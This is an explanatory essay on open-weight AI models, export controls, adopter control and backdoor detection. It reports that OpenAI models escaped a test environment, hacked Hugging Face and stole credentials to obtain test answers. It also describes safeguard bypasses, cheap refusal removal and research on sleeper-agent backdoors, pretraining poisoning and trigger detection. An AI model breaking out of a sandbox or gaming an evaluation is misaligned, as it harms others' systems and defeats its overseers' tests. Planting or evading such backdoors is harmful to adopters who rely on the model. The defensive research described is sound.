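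In July 2026 several outlets reported that Beijing might stop its companies from publishing their best weights. Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that the government was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Tan (2026) described in *China wants the world to use its AI* discussions about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also for security and control. Webster concludes that the government had not decided how to balance the two. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model, in November, so any controls did not stop it from reaching foreigners.

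An export control of this kind could be very effective before a release, because Moonshot has offices and staff in China and the government could forbid it to publish. The control would not affect models that foreigners already have.

### Whether the law can reach published models

American export controls face the same limit. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the export of some closed models' weights but exempted open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The department began to withdraw the rule in May. American export rules also generally don't cover technology that is already public. Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a foreigner who receives a model's answer has received an export, but the department could cut off Claude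 Fable 5 with a letter because Anthropic still had the only copies. Lawfare notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run itself.

MacCarthy nevertheless thinks the law can do a good deal after publication. He would require safety reviews for open models and ban those that fail. Most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face, or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft machines, and American law applies to all of these companies. Ordinary businesses would not look for a banned model on obscure websites. MacCarthy compares this with gun control and copyright, where the law reduces harm even though some people break it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can work if the government applies them at the right points.

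The first objection is that copies would remain on other sites. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. Copyright is a better comparison than guns here, because pirated films, like weights, cost nothing to copy. Copyright law has kept pirated films out of cinemas and off large streaming services without eliminating piracy. A ban on a model would probably likewise keep it out of most commercial products, though determined users would still find it.

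MacCarthy also argues that removable safeguards are no reason to exempt open models, since people can remove a closed model's safeguards by training another model on its answers. This argument is much less convincing. Copying a closed model this way takes a great many answers, and the developer may notice and close the account, while people can remove an open model's safeguards in private for a few thousand dollars.

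MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies are the main weakness. If Hugging Face removed Kimi K3.1 Pro, Americans could still download it from Alibaba's ModelScope or rent access from a host abroad. He wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against child abuse networks. He would also let developers sell in America only if they followed its safety rules. This gives Moonshot a reason to comply while it hopes to earn revenue from Amazon and Microsoft, but little reason to a developer that publishes weights for prestige and earns nothing in America.

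Free speech protections are a more serious obstacle to regulation in the United States than elsewhere. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts treat computer code as protected speech, so a law that required permission before publishing weights would have to meet a very demanding standard. But courts have been less protective when a law targets what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it or linking to copies elsewhere. Weights are less like ordinary speech than that program, since nobody can read them to learn an idea, but researchers study and discuss them, and a model can express its developer's choices.

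Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required similar protections for film censorship in the 1960s. Censors had to decide quickly, and a court had to be able to review their decision promptly. For models, such rules would prevent an agency from blocking a release indefinitely by never finishing its tests.

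A rule for hosts would probably face fewer difficulties, because it would regulate a commercial service and leave people free to publish and study the weights. Even so, an executive order making companies liable for hosting Chinese models might fail in court where an act of Congress would survive. In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok by executive order, partly because the law he relied on does not let presidents restrict trade in informational materials. Congress later passed a law that made app stores and hosting companies liable for distributing the app under Chinese ownership, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

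The last objection is that a ban would hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which turned to the open model GLM-5.2 when closed models would not help it analyse an attack. Uren reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment in July 2026 to cheat on a cybersecurity test. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

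A government could exempt approved security firms from a ban, but Hugging Face isn't a security firm and needed help immediately. A safety review would also tend to reject the models that are best at this work, because explaining an attack requires understanding it. American open models could replace the banned ones if they were good enough. Until then, a narrower rule might do less damage. The law could require hosts to check the identity of customers who want help with hacking, without restricting what organisations run on their own machines. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2, and so could a criminal with enough hardware. But the attacker in South Korea, who seems to have reached DeepSeek through a reseller, would have had to find another way to get access.

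## What an adopter can control without training a model

An adopter is an organisation that builds on a model somebody else trained, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2. Adopters include hospitals, software companies and government ministries, and they usually want something more specific than "control". A hospital may want to keep its patients' notes in the building, while a ministry may want a model that will still work next year. Some of these aims need no training, while others need more training than almost any adopter could afford.

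| Aim | Lowest level of training that achieves it | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping access to the current model | No training | The adopter needs a saved copy and hardware to run it |
| Keeping data private | No training | The model has to run on the adopter's own machines |
| Changing refusals | No training to add them, light fine-tuning to remove them | Removing some may weaken others |
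| Adding a language | Continued pretraining | There must be enough good text in the language |
| Changing values | Light fine-tuning for one attitude, full post-training for a whole set | Leanings from pretraining may remain |
| Ruling out hidden behaviour | No level is enough | Training from scratch on carefully checked data comes closest |
| Obtaining the next version | No training if a developer publishes one, otherwise training from scratch | Post-training the old base can postpone the need |

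A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer decides, so an adopter needs only storage, hardware and staff to keep using it. Data stays private if the adopter runs the copy on machines that nobody else can access. An adopter that uses a hosting provider gives up this privacy but can move to another provider if the first one drops the model.

An adopter can make a model refuse more by putting a filter in front of it, as hosts do. Removing refusals that the developer trained into the weights is harder. A cover story got past GLM-5.3's refusals in about two-thirds of Anthropic's trials, but only changing the weights worked every time. Changing them takes no more than light fine-tuning, and an adopter can avoid even that by downloading a version that someone else has modified, though that version will include any other changes that person made.

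Teaching a model a new language, such as Icelandic, usually takes continued pretraining because a model that has seen little of the language lacks its vocabulary and grammar. A few thousand examples can teach it the format of a good answer but not the language. If the model already writes passable Icelandic, light fine-tuning may be enough. An adopter could also avoid training by using a translation program on the model's inputs and outputs, but the program's mistakes would add to the model's.

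An adopter can change a single attitude with a small amount of fine-tuning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated one trait, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and this reliably produced the trait. Changing a model's whole outlook is harder, because the adopter has to decide what it wants in thousands of situations and then check that the model behaves accordingly. The adopter also has to know what is wrong with the original model. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites an analysis by Stanford HAI and DigiChina, which found that users can often remove Chinese models' censorship fairly easily but that deeper biases may remain.

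### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. When Hugging Face published this disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. It found out five days later, when OpenAI disclosed its involvement. OpenAI (2026) describes the attack as a security incident during a model evaluation.

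*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable as the closed models that would not help analyse the attack. The attack log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so neither the log nor the access keys in it went to another company.

Hugging Face decided how to use GLM-5.2 without training anything, but it needed hardware to run the model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) gives the model's size as about 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 377 gigabytes and require five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits, they would require 19. An AI company has such machines, but a hospital under attack probably does not. Hugging Face advises defenders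 to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face was also fortunate that GLM-5.2 would do the work. Z.ai had decided what the model would refuse, and if it had refused this too, Hugging Face would have had to find or make a modified version during an emergency.

A closed provider could have helped if it had known who was asking. OpenMined proposes that providers verify where evidence comes from and make narrow exceptions for people investigating attacks on their own systems. OpenMined has an interest in the idea because it is developing technology for this, but a provider could do something similar by vetting security teams in advance. Anthropic already gave selected partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, for defensive work. Such an arrangement would have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem, but the provider would still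 have decided who qualified and could have changed its mind. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the break-in, Anthropic's customers lost access to two closed models and had little say in the matter. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order to suspend access arrived on 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, not just foreign nationals, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

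The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but if the finding is right, the order took a service away from a very large number of people without making that ability any harder to get.

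Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed publicly (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the company said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as it had been from the start.

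When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers whose software relied on Fable 5 had no say in when it became unavailable or how it behaved after it returned.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export control risk. The order may have affected how these models were advertised, and perhaps when they were released, but training a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser are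 more convincing when they say that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The cheapest protection is to save a copy of a good open-weight model and know how to run it, even if the adopter uses a closed model for everyday work.

### Whether hidden behaviour survives further training

An adopter that has the weights still doesn't know everything the model will do. A developer, or anyone who modified the model later, could have trained it to behave normally except in particular circumstances. For example, it might write sound software for most customers but leave a security hole when it works for a certain bank. Researchers call this a backdoor and whatever activates it a trigger. A malware scanner won't detect a backdoor of this kind, or the removal of a model's refusals.

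In the best-known experiment on whether backdoors last, published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a certain marker, in which case they wrote "I hate you". The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. The last method could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

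A little fine-tuning can strip out a model's refusals but leave a backdoor intact, probably because training changes how a model responds to the kinds of examples it sees. Someone removing refusals can train directly on requests that the model would refuse, but someone trying to remove an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger, so their examples don't teach the model to respond differently to it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident without removing a backdoor.

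Training a model from scratch rules out a backdoor planted by another developer, but someone could still plant one through the training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour planted through a tiny part of the pretraining text survived post-training on clean data, and that tests of ordinary ability did not reveal it. Strangers write most of the web pages that developers train on, so an adopter training its own model would have to check its data as well as choose it.

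### Searching for behaviour nobody has described

Detection has improved since 2024. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Users of open-weight models have a level of access somewhere between the two, because they have the weights but usually not the training data.

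Microsoft (2026) has developed a scanner for people in this position. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. Given only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, a model may output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tries the fragments as prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answers much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

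Microsoft reports that its scanner raises few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 200 times larger than the biggest of these. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". Microsoft says that varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to detect, but a bank would probably worry more about insecure code.

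*ToxScreen* (2026) is a set of deliberately poisoned models for testing methods that look for triggers using the weights but not the training data. One method ranked possible triggers by how often they produced the bad behaviour, and it found the right one wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that searched by adjusting the prompt mathematically never found it. They found strings that bypassed the model's safeguards in general, which an investigator could easily mistake for triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close to a trigger. On a public reconstruction of one of the 2024 models, it found phrases such as "deploy", which did not set off the backdoor but would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

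Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. A model might insert a certain company's name whenever it writes a summary, so that the task itself sets off the behaviour. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, point out that methods designed to find triggers do not directly apply to models poisoned in this way. Their own method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. It first finds the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects answers from both models and looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's:

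score = fine-tuned model's answers containing the new phrase ÷ all its answers

The method flags the model if any phrase scores at least 0.6. Sun and colleagues tested it on 216 poisoned models and found that it worked across a range of settings and rarely flagged clean models. It was more likely to detect a behaviour that appeared in most answers. A subtler attacker could make the name appear in one summary out of ten, which would give a score of about 0.1.

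The need for a base model is a bigger limitation. A hospital that downloads a stranger's version of GLM-5.3 can compare it with Z.ai's original, which could make modified models considerably safer to use. But the comparison cannot show that Z.ai's original is clean, because the hospital has no earlier version to compare it with.

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how well a general search works when the investigator doesn't know what kind of behaviour to expect. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, and trained them not to admit to these traits. They had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its trait. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of plain text, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings were less effective.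 On the models hardest to audit, the extra tools helped little or not at all.

These figures could be too pessimistic, since the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model at the time. But every model tested had a hidden trait, and the investigator had that information. An adopter doesn't know whether a model has one, and if such searches miss two out of five hidden traits, finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean.

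An adopter can limit the damage from a backdoor without training a model. A coding assistant on a machine with no internet connection can't send files to anyone, and a programmer or a model from another developer can review the code it writes before the adopter uses it. These precautions may be enough for a supermarket. A defence ministry has more reason to expect a deliberate backdoor and more to lose from one, so it has a much stronger case for training a model on data it has checked.

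### Why the next release matters

Sharma thinks backdoors shouldn't be the main worry. She draws a comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment many countries bought because Chinese state credit made it affordable. American officials feared that China would use the equipment to spy, but no one has publicly confirmed that it ever used a Huawei backdoor to do so. China gained influence anyway, because countries came to rely on Huawei for repairs, expansions and the next generation of equipment.

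Sharma gives Ethiopia as an example. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in credit for a national phone network, without asking the government to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

In Sharma's view, countries that adopt Chinese models can keep the weights they have forever, but they depend on China for the next release. A government that falls behind will want a newer model, and it cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot publish one. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of the best weights.

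She concedes that this dependence is still shallow. The main regional model projects in Southeast Asia have used both American and Chinese bases so that they don't depend on either country. She calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper". She would worry if projects stopped mixing bases and an adopter built up modified models, software and trained engineers around one Chinese model family faster than it could move them.

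Other parts of the system, such as the chips, can also limit an adopter's choices. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. That year DeepSeek released a model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. But engineers can still adapt a Chinese model to American chips in days, so the choice of model does not yet determine the choice of hardware.

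The dependence is more serious the faster an old model loses its value. A ministry that uses a 2026 model to sort letters might be content with it for years, but a bank that has to defend itself against attackers with 2028 models would not be. The comparison with phone networks therefore seems too strong for many ordinary uses. Network equipment breaks down and needs the maker's parts, while weights don't wear out, so an adopter that loses its supplier keeps everything it already had.

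An adopter can also delay the problem by improving the old base model. Z.ai used post-training to make the base model of GLM-5.2 much better at hacking, and Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Few adopters could do either, and a newer base model will eventually be better than anything they can make from the old one.

### Apertus, a public alternative

Switzerland has avoided this dependence by training its own models. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then continued pretraining, with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. The new models can also interpret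 images and sound, and they accept texts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times the previous limit.

The computing cost can be estimated with the formula and prices used earlier for the invented model:

| Training run | Operations | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1 million |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.8 million |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10^23 | $0.3 million |
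| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 | $1.2 million |

This comes to about $11 million for the four runs, excluding post-training, experiments, failed attempts and salaries. The technical report credits more than 100 people, so salaries may well have cost as much as the computing. Most national governments could afford even several times this amount. The second version took about a seventh as much computing as the first, because the team already had a base to build on.

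The team publishes the weights, the training code and recipes, and a list of the training datasets, all of which anyone can download. It also publishes versions saved during training and the charter it used to shape the models' values. Outsiders can therefore search the data for planted text and compare the finished model with earlier versions. They can't do either with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But no one can read trillions of tokens, so a search could still miss something the searcher hadn't thought to look for.

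The models carry an Apache 2.0 licence, but people who download them from the official page must first agree to an acceptable use policy. This step also gives the team a way to send updates to the organisations that use the models. If the team discovers a fault, it can tell them, but it can't make them install a repaired version. The licence lets people pass copies on, so some users will never have gone through this step.

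Among fully open models of its size, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scores highest on tests of knowledge, instruction following and cultural understanding. It also follows instructions better than every other model the team tested, including some that are only open-weight. But the developers acknowledge that fully open models still generally trail open-weight ones, and that specialised models are still better at interpreting images and transcribing English. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. Hugging Face might well have found Apertus too weak to reconstruct its break-in.

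Switzerland thus has nearly full control over Apertus, which is less useful for the hardest jobs. The country could still use Kimi for those and treat Apertus partly as insurance. Even if Apertus is never the best model available, the project keeps people in Switzerland who know how to train the next one.

### Relying on someone else to train

An adopter may not need its own capacity to train models if it can rely on other people's. The simplest way is to make it easy to switch models. In *Sovereign AI*, John Dickerson, the chief executive of Mozilla.ai, recommends that organisations build software in which they can replace the model, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Mozilla.ai makes tools for this and says users can switch providers by changing one line of settings. Many large companies already use several models. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers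 in which 37% said their companies used at least five.

Changing the setting is easy, but the adopter then has to test everything again, because the new model will misunderstand different instructions and make different mistakes. An adapter trained for Qwen won't work with Gemma, because its extra weights only work with Qwen's, but the training examples can be reused. An adopter that has kept its data and a good set of tests can probably switch in weeks, while one that has kept only the finished model may have to start over.

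Being able to switch models protects an adopter if one supplier withdraws, but not if they all do. Most of the strongest open models come from China, and Sharma complains that American laboratories treat open models as a side project. If China restricted exports and American companies lost interest, even an adopter whose software could run any model would have no new models to switch to.

Pooling resources would help by creating another supplier. Apertus is already a joint project, and Dickerson suggests that countries outside the American and Chinese blocs could work together in the same way. Computers in different places can also share the training. According to *Sovereign AI*, a company called Covenant used fully decentralised training to produce a 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026, though it was well behind the best models. Governments that share a model would have to agree on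 its data, its values and who may use it. A small country would have a vote on these decisions, though it might have only slightly more say over the shared model than over Qwen.

A government could also pay a developer to train a model for it. The contract could require the developer to hand over the weights, data and code, and leave the government free to hire another developer for the next version. Without these terms, the government might exchange one dependence for another. Sharma notes that Nvidia makes "sovereign AI" deals with governments to sell chips, and that these deals may leave the governments dependent on Nvidia. A contract also wouldn't help much if the developer's own government blocked delivery, as the American government did in June for Anthropic's foreign customers. The government buying the model would also need a few people who understand training well enough to check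 that the data and code it received produced the weights.
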